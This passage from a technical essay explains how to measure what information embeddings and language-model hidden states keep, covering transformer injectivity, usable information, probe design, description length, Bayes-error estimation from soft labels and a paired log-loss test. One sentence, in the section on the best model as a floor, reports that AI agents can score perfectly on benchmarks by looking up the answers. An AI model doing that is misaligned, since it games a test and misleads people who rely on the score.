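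The proof treats the squared distance between two texts' hidden states as a function of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The network's components are real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes them around every point, so this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one parameter setting that separates the two texts, in which the last position copies the first token at which they differ. Random starting values therefore have zero probability of falling in the set where the distance is zero. Training does not lead there either, because a training step can stretch and bend a region of parameter settings but cannot flatten a region with volume into one without.

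The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, smooth activation functions and a limit on the length of the text. An engineer can still force a collision, for example by giving two tokens identical starting vectors.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in six language models, counting two states as a collision if they were less than a millionth apart. They found none among 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. They then took the ten texts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave 343 billion pairs per model, and they again found no collisions. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers a text from its hidden states by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from the small model GPT-2 without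 an error, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. The algorithm needs the states at every position, not only the last.

Rounding can make different inputs produce the same hidden state. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no such collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with hidden states rounded to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, it reports a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers.

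If the hidden state Z and the text X determine each other, then I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y) for every target Y, whether Y is the sentiment of a review, its author or its number of commas. The theorem holds even for an untrained network with random parameters. A test of sufficiency in Shannon's sense would therefore pass a good language model and an untrained one alike, so passing it is almost no evidence of whether the embedding is useful. The theorem does not cover embeddings made by averaging, shortening or heavily rounding the hidden states, so these may have lost information about Y.

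According to Nikolaou and colleagues, a probe's failure on a hidden state is not due to missing information. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that recovery has a single right answer, but the difficulty is computing it efficiently. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) accordingly counts a model as invertible only if someone can find an inverting function in practice.

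### Usable information

Xu and colleagues build the reader's limits into the definition of information. They start from a predictor family V, the set of models the reader may use, such as all linear classifiers or all networks of a certain size. Write H_V(Y|Z) for the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in V can reach from Z, and H_V(Y) for the lowest it can reach without seeing Z. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

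I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z)

The family must include predictors that ignore the input, so that seeing Z can never make the best predictor worse. Usable information is then never negative, and it is zero if Y and Z are independent. Usable information equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, if V contains linear predictors with bell-curve errors of fixed spread. The notation has an arrow because usable information depends on direction. For example, if V contains everything that a computer can calculate in reasonable time, it may be easy to predict an encrypted message from the original but almost impossible to predict the original from the encrypted message.

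For example, embedding B has the codes "top", "middle" and "bottom", with P(Y=1) equal to 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, and carries 0.357 bits about Y. Suppose that the reader can only use logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities, on a single number. With the codes written as 1, 0 and −1, logistic regression can match all three probabilities exactly, so the usable information is the full 0.357 bits. With the codes written as 0, 1 and −1, the group with the highest P(Y=1) is in the middle of the scale, and logistic regression fits badly because its curve can only rise or only fall. The best log-loss is then 0.946 bits, so the usable information is 1 − 0.946 = 0.054 bits, which is 0.303 bits less than with the first numbering.

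Processing can increase usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for it. The difference I_V(X→Y) − I_V(Z→Y) can therefore be negative, and a value of zero does not show that nothing was lost. Testers can avoid this problem by comparing a predictor given Z with one given both Z and X.

Usable information is easy to estimate. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, train a small network to predict Y from Z and subtract its held-out log-loss from the entropy of Y. They applied this method to an image classifier trained only to predict whether a picture's class number, from ten classes, was odd or even. Early in training, the usable information about the exact class rose, although the training labels never included it. Around the hundredth pass through the data, the information about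 the exact class fell again, while the information about whether the number was odd or even rose towards its maximum of 1 bit.

Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples and grows with the complexity of the family. The bound is conservative. For linear prediction with inputs, targets and weights of length at most 1, it guarantees with 90 per cent confidence that 10,000 examples give an error below about 0.32 nats, but most gaps of interest are much smaller than that. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) mentions the further assumptions that the training and held-out data come from the same distribution and that training finds the best member of V. Nobody can guarantee the second when V is a family of large language models.

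### Sufficiency for a particular reader

*Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (Dubois, Kiela and colleagues, 2020) redefines sufficiency and minimality in terms of usable information. In its setup, an engineer supplies the embedding and a client trains a classifier from a family V on it.

An embedding is V-sufficient if no other embedding has more usable information about Y for the classifier family V. Some classifier in V can then use it to reach the lowest log-loss that the family can reach from any embedding. This may differ from the lowest log-loss that the family can reach from the raw input.

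V-minimality limits what the client could learn by mistake. If each photograph of a dog is given an arbitrary label, A or B, the usable information about these labels is measured by how well a classifier in V can recover them from the embedding. A V-sufficient embedding is V-minimal if this information, averaged over all such labellings and all classes, is as low as possible. A classifier that cannot tell one dog from another cannot treat training dogs differently from new ones. Dubois and colleagues proved that with such an embedding, every classifier in V that fits the training data best also reaches the best possible loss on new data. The theorem requires the input to determine the label completely, so it does not cover tasks like the four-input example, where Y stays uncertain.

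To approximate this, the engineer trains an ordinary classifier on the real task and several extra classifiers to recover arbitrary labels, and adjusts the embedding to make the extra ones fail. A setting β controls how much weight the extra classifiers have in training. When Dubois and colleagues printed handwritten digits over photographs as a distraction, raising β made the digits harder to read from the embedding and helped the model classify new photographs. When β was too high, the embedding also lost information about the real classes.

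An experiment on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, tested the choice of family. The engineer trained embeddings for readers of different widths, and clients fitted classifiers of various widths to them. Each client did best with the embedding trained for a reader of its own width. The worst results came from narrow networks reading embeddings trained for wide ones. Shannon's sufficiency corresponds to a reader of infinite width, so an embedding trained only for sufficiency works poorly for a client with a narrow network.

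Another experiment compared training methods. Many classifiers can fit the same training data, so Dubois and colleagues measured log-loss on new data for both an average classifier and the worst one they could find.

| How the engineer trained the embedding | Average log-loss | Worst log-loss |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | 4.62 | 10.23 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off units) | 1.49 | 1.90 |
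| Penalty on a bound for I(X;Z) | 1.76 | 1.82 |
| Minimal for a smaller family than the client's | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Minimal for the client's family | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Minimal for a larger family | 1.74 | 1.94 |

Matching the family gave the best result. In ordinary training, where one person trains the embedding and the classifier together, the method did slightly worse than dropout.

Dubois and colleagues also trained 562 image networks with different settings and measured how far each was from V-minimal. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the drop in accuracy from training to new data. The best of four older measures had a correlation of 0.39, although an earlier study had reported 0.48 for a version of that measure.

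### How strong should a probe be?

Researchers who study language models had been arguing for some time about which family of probes to use. A typical probe predicts a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the model's hidden state for that word. If the probe is accurate, the hidden state may contain the grammar, or the probe may have learned it from its training labels.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a check for whether a probe finds information in a representation or learns the task itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same in every sentence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. They argued that the probe has to learn them itself, because the labels have nothing to do with language. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy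 on the random one. On parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective, which favours simple probes.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite. If the aim is to find out how much a hidden state says about parts of speech, the quantity to estimate is mutual information, and any probe's log-loss gives a lower bound on it:

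I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − log-loss of the probe

A better probe raises the bound, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. They see no difference between learning the task and finding the structure in the representation. They also object to the random task. A lookup table solves it for every word that appeared in training, so selectivity penalises a probe for memorising, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

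Pimentel and colleagues assume that every word in every sentence gets a unique hidden state in BERT, a language model from 2018. They conclude that the hidden states of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language and nothing about BERT. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved a similar uniqueness for decoder-only models, which do not include BERT.

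Pimentel and colleagues then ran strong probes in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. BERT did better in only five of the eleven languages. In Basque and Finnish it did worse by 0.06 bits. True mutual information can't be lower for BERT, because its hidden state identifies the word and so contains at least as much information as the word's fastText vector. The probes had not learned to extract all of it from a finite training set. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in every language, but by at most 12 per cent of the total uncertainty. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should work out how to measure "ease of extraction".

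Hewitt and Liang's check also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74 per cent on the random task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. By selectivity, the gap between those scores, it looked like the worst probe, although other tests in the paper suggested that it learned the least by itself. The paper questions the assumption that random labels cannot be in the representation. A hidden state that identifies a word also determines any label assigned to that word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found in theory and in experiments that random control labels and random control representations are equivalent ways to correct a probe's score, so the two camps' baselines differ less than their arguments suggest.

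The disagreement is mostly about which quantity to measure. Pimentel and colleagues are right that the strongest probe gives the best estimate of the information present. But for a language model's hidden states, the theorem already establishes how much information is present, and the open question is how easily a given reader can extract it.

### Counting the reader's data

Ease of extraction depends partly on how many labels a probe needs. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure this by the number of bits one person needs to send the labels to another who already has the embeddings. In their online code, the sender transmits a first small block of labels without any predictions. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far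 before each new block. The total number of bits sent is the description length.

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels. The first 100 take 1 bit each to encode. If a probe trained on them has an average log-loss of 0.6 bits on the next 400, those take 240 bits. If the retrained probe has an average log-loss of 0.4 bits on the last 500, those take 200 bits. The total is 540 bits instead of 1,000. An embedding from which a probe learns quickly gives a shorter code than one from which it learns slowly, even if both lead to the same accuracy in the end.

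Voita and Titov tried this on ELMo, another language model from 2018. From its lowest layer, a probe scored 93.7 per cent on real parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random labels better. But the real labels had the shorter description length, 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones. Accuracy favoured the random labels for eight of the ten probe designs they tried, while description length never did. Description length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly. In a similar experiment one layer up, the probe's accuracy was 97.8 per cent for the trained model and 95.7 per cent for a version with random weights, while the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

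Description length still depends on data set size. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, plot a probe's log-loss against the number of training labels. Probe accuracy corresponds to one point on this curve, mutual information to its limit as the number of labels grows, and description length to the area under it up to the number of labels available. If the curves for two representations cross, their ranking depends on how many labels are used.

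They propose fixing a target log-loss ε first and measuring the cost of reaching it. The ε-sample complexity is the smallest number of labels at which the probe's log-loss is at most ε. The surplus description length adds up the excess over ε along the way:

SDL = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over n = 1, 2, 3, …

where L(n) is the log-loss after n labels. They tested three representations of handwritten digits with a target of ε = 0.1.

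| Representation | Log-loss, 60 labels | Log-loss, 31,936 labels | Labels needed | Surplus description length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on other photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| Autoencoder trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 | More than 31,936 | More than 1,705 |

The autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, looks best with 60 labels but is the worst with 31,936. The new measures would not have misled anyone at 60 labels, because none of the three representations had reached the target and the method reports only a lower bound in that case. Whitney and colleagues suggest setting the target, ε, to the log-loss of a large model trained on the raw input. Their measures still depend on the probe and how it is trained.

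### Probes on recent models

People can easily mistake a probe's limits for a loss of information. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which a linear probe could tell true statements from false ones in the early and middle layers of a language model but did less well in later layers. The text concludes that the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. If the model meets the conditions of the theorem, the information cannot be lost, because the later states still determine the statement. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar dip even when a linear probe only had to identify the token the model was reading. The probe did this easily in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then improved somewhat before a final decline.

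A stronger probe sometimes succeeds where a simpler one fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested six models on twelve tasks with increasingly flexible probes. The simplest, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to an earlier hidden state, and it succeeded in 61 of the 72 combinations of model and task. A version with a learned adjustment succeeded in one more, a two-layer network in another five, and no probe succeeded in the remaining five. The control task was essential for interpreting the two-layer network's results. When the task was to name an object's colour, the network had the right answer among its top ten guesses in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, but with random labels it did so in 88 to 99 per cent.

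In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones, but both led to the same conclusions about which model was better and in which layers.

Controls also need to account for patterns in the data that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. Transplanting states from early in the reasoning succeeds more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes did better than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.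 On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### Choosing the family

The test should use the reader that the embedding will actually have, trained in the same way and on about as many labels. If a clinic will fit logistic regression to 500 labelled scans, the tester should do the same, repeat this with several random samples of 500, and measure the log-loss on other patients. Testing with a large network trained on 100,000 scans would not show how well the clinic's model will perform. If a company plans to train a large network on the embedding, a linear probe would underrate it. The experiments with matched widths by Dubois and colleagues support matching the reader, and the crossing curves of Whitney and colleagues show why the number of labels should match too.

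When the tester does not know which kind of model will use the representation, it is better to report the log-loss for a few model families than for one. These should range from linear models to stronger ones, each at several training sizes, so that a later user can look up the closest case. The report should name the families, because "the embedding keeps the diagnosis" can be true for a neural network and false for logistic regression.

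A failed probe needs more careful interpretation than a successful one because, as Sevetlidis notes, the information may be absent, the probe too simple, the sample too small, or the training faulty. A claim that an embedding does not reveal something, such as the names in a patient's record, has to hold against the most capable attacker, not just the clinic's classifier. A linear probe that fails to find the names offers little reassurance when an algorithm like that of Nikolaou and colleagues can recover the whole text from the hidden states.

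## Estimating how much information there was to keep

Suppose the best possible classifier using an embedding picks the correct class, out of ten equally common ones, 90 per cent of the time. If no classifier could do better with the full input, the embedding may have lost no information about the class. If the full input always determines the class, the embedding has lost between 0.20 and 0.79 bits. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs to know I(X;Y), the information the full input X carries about the class Y.

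Since I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), the estimate has two parts. The first, the label entropy H(Y), is calculated from the class frequencies. It is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits for ten balanced classes and 0.286 bits for a disease that affects 5 per cent of patients. I(X;Y) cannot exceed H(Y), and equals it when the input determines the label.

The second part, H(Y|X), depends on how ambiguous the inputs are. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) is about inferring pupils' algebra misconceptions from their answers, and some wrong answers fit several misconceptions. It proves that no classifier's error rate on such an answer can be lower than one minus the probability of the most likely explanation. If three misconceptions are equally likely, the minimum error rate is two thirds, and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty remain.

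Usually nobody knows these probabilities. One could estimate I(X;Y) directly from samples, but as Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) argue in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, neural estimators are reliable only if the dependence has a low-dimensional structure. With labelled data, estimating H(Y|X) or the Bayes error is often easier.

### What an error rate says about information

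The Bayes error e limits H(Y|X) from both sides. The upper limit is Fano's inequality, which for K classes is

H(Y|X) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K − 1)

To see why, suppose somebody tells you whether your best guess is right. That answer gives you at most h(e) bits. If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the true class is one of the K − 1 others, and identifying it takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits.

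The lower limit is H(Y|X) ≥ 2e. With two classes, this holds because the entropy curve h(p) lies above the straight line 2p between p = 0 and p = ½. With more classes, suppose an input's most likely class has probability q. If q is at least ½, merging the other classes into one cannot increase the entropy, so the two-class argument applies. If q is below ½, the entropy is at least −log₂ q, which is more than 2(1 − q).

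For ten balanced classes and a Bayes error of 5 per cent, the upper limit on H(Y|X) is 0.286 + 0.05 × 3.170 = 0.445 bits and the lower limit is 0.10 bits, so I(X;Y) is between 2.88 and 3.22 bits. It reaches the lower end when, for every input, one class has a probability of 95 per cent and the other nine share the remaining 5 per cent equally. It reaches the upper end when nine inputs in ten determine the class and the tenth leaves two classes equally likely.

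The same limits apply to the embedding. If the best classifier that uses it is right 90 per cent of the time, I(Z;Y) is between 2.54 and 3.12 bits. The information gap depends on the Bayes error of the input.

| Bayes error from the input | I(X;Y), bits | Possible information gap, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.32 | 0.20 to 0.79 |
| 5% | 2.88 to 3.22 | at least 0.007, at most 0.69 |
| 10% | 2.54 to 3.12 | 0 to 0.59 |

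The 0.007 in the middle row comes from the square-root bound of Györfi and colleagues, which implies that an error rate five percentage points higher requires a gap of at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits. In the last row, the best guess from the embedding is correct as often as the best guess from the input, but the embedding can still have lost more than half a bit.

*When Information Is Not Enough* (2026) gives an example in which Y is a fair coin toss and a witness reports it correctly 80 per cent of the time. Adding a second, independent witness of the same quality leaves the Bayes error at 20 per cent, because when the two disagree you can only guess, and when they agree you would have followed the first one anyway. But the information about Y rises from 0.278 to 0.461 bits, because agreement makes the report 94 per cent reliable. A tester who only counted errors would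 conclude that an embedding could safely drop the second witness's report.

### Repeated labels

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Bayes error for two classes without training a model. The method uses soft labels, which give the probability c that an item belongs to class 1. The best guess is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c), so the Bayes error is the average of this probability over all items. Averaging the binary entropy h(c) instead gives H(Y|X).

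The method does not need the inputs, so a hospital could use it on doctors' stated confidence without sharing any patient's data. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is right on average, and with 10,000 of them it is within 0.7 percentage points of the true value at least 95 per cent of the time.

Exact soft labels are rare, so the usual method is to ask several people to label each item and use the share who choose class 1. This underestimates the uncertainty. Suppose an item is equally likely to be in either class and three people label it. A quarter of the time all three agree, and the item looks certain. Otherwise the vote is two to one. On average, the estimated error is 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the estimated entropy is 0.69 bits instead of 1. Most benchmarks have only one label per item, so the share is always 0 or 1. The method then estimates the Bayes error as zero and I(X;Y)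 as H(Y), however noisy the labels are.

Two independent labels per item are enough to give an upper bound on I(X;Y) without this bias. For two classes, a pair of labels differs with probability 2c(1 − c), and h(c) is at least 4c(1 − c), so H(Y|X) is at least twice the disagreement rate. In the four-input example, pairs would disagree 29.5 per cent of the time, so H(Y|X) is at least 0.59 bits and I(X;Y) is at most 0.41, compared with the true value of 0.360.

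Ishida and colleagues tested their estimator on CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 human labels for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test photographs. They split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways. Each time, a Vision Transformer image classifier had a lower error rate than the estimated Bayes error, which should be impossible. They traced this to a difference in how the two sets of labels were made. CIFAR-10's makers found the pictures by searching for the name of each class and then shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, while the CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken versions and were less sure of the class. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels drawn from CIFAR-10H, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimate.

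They also collected several labels per image for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The estimated Bayes error was 3.48 per cent, and a standard network had an error of 3.85 per cent. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, they treated reviewers' scores as soft labels for acceptance and estimated Bayes errors between 6.8 and 9.6 per cent for 2017 to 2023. This assumes that the chairs accept each paper as if at random, with the probability implied by its scores.

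Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that averaging votes always makes the estimate of the Bayes error too low, and that this bias shrinks quickly when few items are close calls. For 10,000 photographs with 50 labels each, the older bound allowed a bias of up to 0.557, which is useless because the Bayes error cannot exceed 0.5. Their new bound is 0.00276, but it assumes that the Bayes error is below 0.05 per cent, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, gets 1.2 per cent from the CIFAR-10H votes for a similar grouping. With 1.2 per cent in the formula, the bound is about 0.016, which is larger than the estimate itself (0.012).

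### Soft labels that are wrong

Soft labels can also be systematically too cautious or too confident. The usual remedy is to calibrate them by adjusting the probabilities until they match how often the events happen. Ushio and colleagues show that calibrated labels can still give a wrong estimate of the Bayes error. If the input perfectly separates two equally common classes but every item has a soft label of 0.5, the labels are perfectly calibrated, because half the items are in class 1. The estimated Bayes error is then 50 per cent, although the true one is zero.

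Their solution assumes only that the soft labels put the items in the right order, and that each item also has one ordinary label from the true distribution. They sort the items by soft label and use isotonic calibration to fit the never-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best matches the ordinary labels. They then average min(c, 1 − c) over the fitted probabilities c. This estimate converges to the true Bayes error, but convergence can be slow, because the guaranteed bound on its error shrinks with the inverse cube root of the number of items. Averaging h(c) over the same probabilities could also give an estimate of H(Y|X), although the guarantee is for the error rate.

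The true Bayes error of real data is unknown, so Ushio and colleagues used a check that Renggli and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It replaces a fraction ρ of the labels with fair coin tosses, which changes the Bayes error from e to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)e, and penalizes estimators that do not follow this change. On CIFAR-10, isotonic calibration had a penalty of 0.003, while beta calibration, a common alternative, had 0.024. Isotonic calibration also did well on most of the other data sets, which included three sets of sentence pairs with 100 labels per pair and a set of 32,829 ICLR papers.

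The error rate is not very informative when one class is rare. If a disease affects 5 per cent of patients, calling everybody healthy is 95 per cent accurate. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the method to two measures that suit such cases: the average of the error rates within each class, and the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. In a simulation with 20 per cent positive cases, distorted soft labels gave estimates far from the true optimum, and the isotonic correction brought them close to it.

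A trained model's own probabilities can be unreliable soft labels, because rescaling them can change the Bayes-error estimate without changing the model's predictions. Khandale shows this with temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. It never changes which class is more likely, so the model's error rate stays the same, but Khandale proves that varying the constant can produce any Bayes-error estimate between 0 and 50 per cent. In one CIFAR-10 task the test error was 1.45 per cent throughout, while the estimate ran from 0.15 to 19 per cent. In each of eight tasks, the largest estimate was between 56 and 980 times the smallest. Choosing the constant that gives the best calibration did not lead to a stable value either.

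### Whose uncertainty the labels measure

Disagreement between annotators is real uncertainty about Y if Y is the label that a random annotator would give, but it may not be if Y is a fact, such as the result of a biopsy. Five radiologists can share a bias and agree on the wrong diagnosis, which makes the estimate of H(Y|X) too small. They can also disagree about a scan that a better reader would diagnose correctly, which makes the estimate too large. Overestimating H(Y|X) is the worse error when testing an embedding, because it lowers the estimate of I(X;Y) and makes the embedding seem to have lost less information than it did.

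Labelling mistakes also lower the ceiling. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds serious errors in about 1 to 4 per cent of the class labels in several image collections. If 4 per cent of the labels in a ten-class set are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, someone who always identifies the correct class still has 0.37 bits of uncertainty about the recorded label, and the ceiling falls from 3.32 to 2.95 bits.

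Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, measured how much these choices matter for GoEmotions, a collection of texts that people labelled by emotion, with about 3.4 annotators per text. With seven classes, raw vote shares gave a lowest possible error of 25.8 per cent, and a method that corrects for the small number of votes gave 39.1 per cent. A widely used classifier had an error of 38.8 per cent, so it could still improve by 13 points according to the first estimate but was already as good as possible according to the second. When Inoshita modelled some votes as random slips and removed them, the raw estimate fell to 19.7 per cent.

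Inoshita concludes only that at least a third of the classifier's error is unavoidable. The paper also splits each text's annotators into two groups, using one to set the limit and the other to score the classifier, so that the same accidental votes do not affect both. The limit holds for these annotators, instructions and classes, and for readers who see only the text.

### The best model gives only a floor

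Many testers skip these steps and compare the embedding with the best available model on the raw input. As with probes, H(Y) minus the model's log-loss is only a lower bound on I(X;Y). An embedding that matches the best model's performance may still have lost information that the model also fails to use. This is quite likely if the embedding comes from the same network.

H(Y|X) gives a better comparison. The information gap equals H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X), and the log-loss of any classifier that reads the embedding is at least H(Y|Z), so

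information gap ≤ log-loss from the embedding − H(Y|X)

Suppose that on ten balanced classes the embedding and the best raw-input model both have a log-loss of 0.50 bits. If repeated labels show that H(Y|X) is 0.45 bits, the embedding has lost at most 0.05 bits. If H(Y|X) is only 0.10 bits, the embedding may have lost up to 0.40 bits, even though it matches the best raw-input model.

Even the floor can be wrong if the test set contains copies of training examples. CIFAR-10's test set contains exact and near copies of training pictures, and a model that has memorised the label of a copy can score better than the input allows. Ishida and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer did slightly worse when other pictures replaced the copies, and much worse on a new test set built to resemble the old one. Duplicates also distort repeated labels, because if somebody copied a picture together with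 its label, the two labels agree automatically and their agreement gives no evidence about uncertainty.

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *ProbabilityBench* that it is becoming harder to assume that a leading model has not fitted the test set, and that AI agents can score perfectly by looking up the answers. Their benchmark avoids this by using simulated cases, such as short memos about papers under review or companies in debt. The designers specify how often each combination of hidden facts occurs and which outcome follows from it, and each memo reveals only some of the facts. Adding up the frequencies of the combinations that fit a memo gives the exact probability of each outcome, and hence the exact Bayes error and I(X;Y). A tester can use such a simulation to check a whole procedure before trusting it on real data.

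Dai and colleagues used it to check estimators that need only one label per input and look at whether similar inputs have the same label. In *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations*, Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi (2025) compared three types of estimator in simulations and found that nearest-neighbour methods, which compare each item with the few most similar ones, were clearly the most accurate. In the peer-review and credit simulations, however, nearest-neighbour estimates were often still above the true Bayes error with 4,000 samples. Overestimating the Bayes error makes the input look less informative than it is, and so makes a lossy embedding look better.

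## Testing by adding the original input back

Estimating I(X;Y) and I(Z;Y) separately and subtracting leaves the tester with the errors of both estimates, and the information gap is often smaller than either error. Labelled data allow a more direct test. If the embedding Z has kept everything relevant to Y, a predictor that already has Z should not improve when it also receives the original input X. The tester can check this as follows:

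1. Split the labelled items into a training set, a validation set and a held-out set. If several items come from one patient or one document, keep them in the same set.
2. Fit a predictor of Y from Z on the training set, and use the validation set to choose its size and settings.
3. Fit a second predictor, from Z and X together, on the same training set, and tune it separately.
4. For each held-out item, subtract the second predictor's log-loss from the first's.
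5. Average these differences and calculate a confidence interval.

A positive average means that the input improved the forecasts.

The second predictor receives Z as well as X, although X determines Z, so that it can use everything the first predictor has. In theory, the best possible log-loss from X alone is the same. In practice, a network trained from scratch on a few thousand scans often does worse than a simple classifier on a good embedding, and the average difference would then be negative.

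Researchers who study language models use the same comparison to measure how much a hidden state adds to a simpler baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) calls this conditional probing and credits it to a 2021 paper by Hewitt and colleagues.

### What the difference measures

Suppose an outcome has true probabilities p(y) for a given item, and a predictor gives it probabilities q(y). The expected log-loss is

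−Σ p(y) log₂ q(y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y) + Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y)/q(y)]

The first term on the right is the entropy, which no predictor can remove. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the prediction is exactly right. Averaged over all items, the first predictor's log-loss is therefore H(Y|Z) plus an excess e₁, and the second's is H(Y|X,Z) plus an excess e₂. Subtracting gives

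average difference = information gap + e₁ − e₂

The tester observes only the left-hand side. If the first predictor uses Z poorly, e₁ is large, which looks like lost information. If the second predictor uses X poorly, e₂ is large, which hides a loss.

The four-input example shows how large these errors can be. Embedding B loses only 0.0036 bits, and the best log-loss from B is 0.643 bits. If logistic regression reads B's three codes as the numbers 0, 1 and −1, however, its log-loss is 0.946. A perfect second predictor has a log-loss of 0.640, so the difference is about 0.31 bits, nearly all of it from e₁. Embedding A loses 0.172 bits, and the best log-loss from A is 0.811. If the first predictor reaches 0.811 and the second learns nothing from X and copies it, the difference is zero.

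The information gap cannot be negative, so if the average difference is clearly below zero, e₂ is larger than e₁. The tester should then improve the second predictor before drawing any conclusion.

### A worked example

Suppose the held-out set has 10,000 items, the average difference is 0.012 bits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.30 bits. The standard error is 0.30/√10,000 = 0.003, and the 95 per cent interval is

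0.012 ± 1.96 × 0.003, or 0.006 to 0.018 bits.

The interval is narrow because the tester compares the predictors item by item. Some items are hard for both predictors, and subtracting one loss from the other removes this shared variation. If the tester had instead scored each predictor on its own sample of 10,000 items, with a standard deviation of 0.90 bits for each predictor's losses, the standard error would be √2 × 0.009 = 0.0127, and the interval would run from −0.013 to 0.037.

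The calculation assumes that the items are independent. If there are several scans per patient, the tester should first add up the differences within each patient, then calculate the standard error across patients. The bootstrap is an alternative to the formula. It draws many new samples from the held-out items, with repeats, and recalculates the average each time. *ISBC* (2026), which compresses pretrained text embeddings into 16-bit codes, uses 2,000 such samples of 1,161 held-out tweets to compare two predictions of each tweet's favourite count. Linear regression on the 16 bits had a 9.0 per cent lower squared error than a constant prediction, and the interval for the paired difference excluded zero. This shows that the bits carry some information about popularity, but finding out what they lost would require comparing them with the tweets.

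In the example, the interval from 0.006 to 0.018 reflects only the random choice of held-out items. It leaves out variation from training, so the tester should retrain both predictors several times with different random starting values and training samples. It also leaves out e₁ − e₂, the difference between the predictors' excesses. If the first predictor's excess is 0.010 bits larger than the second's, the true gap is only about 0.002 bits. If the excesses are equal, the square-root bound on excess risk implies that a gap of 0.018 bits raises the error rate by at most about 8 points.

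Adding held-out data narrows the interval slowly. With the same standard deviation, measuring the average difference to within 0.001 bits would take about 350,000 items.

### Keeping both excesses small

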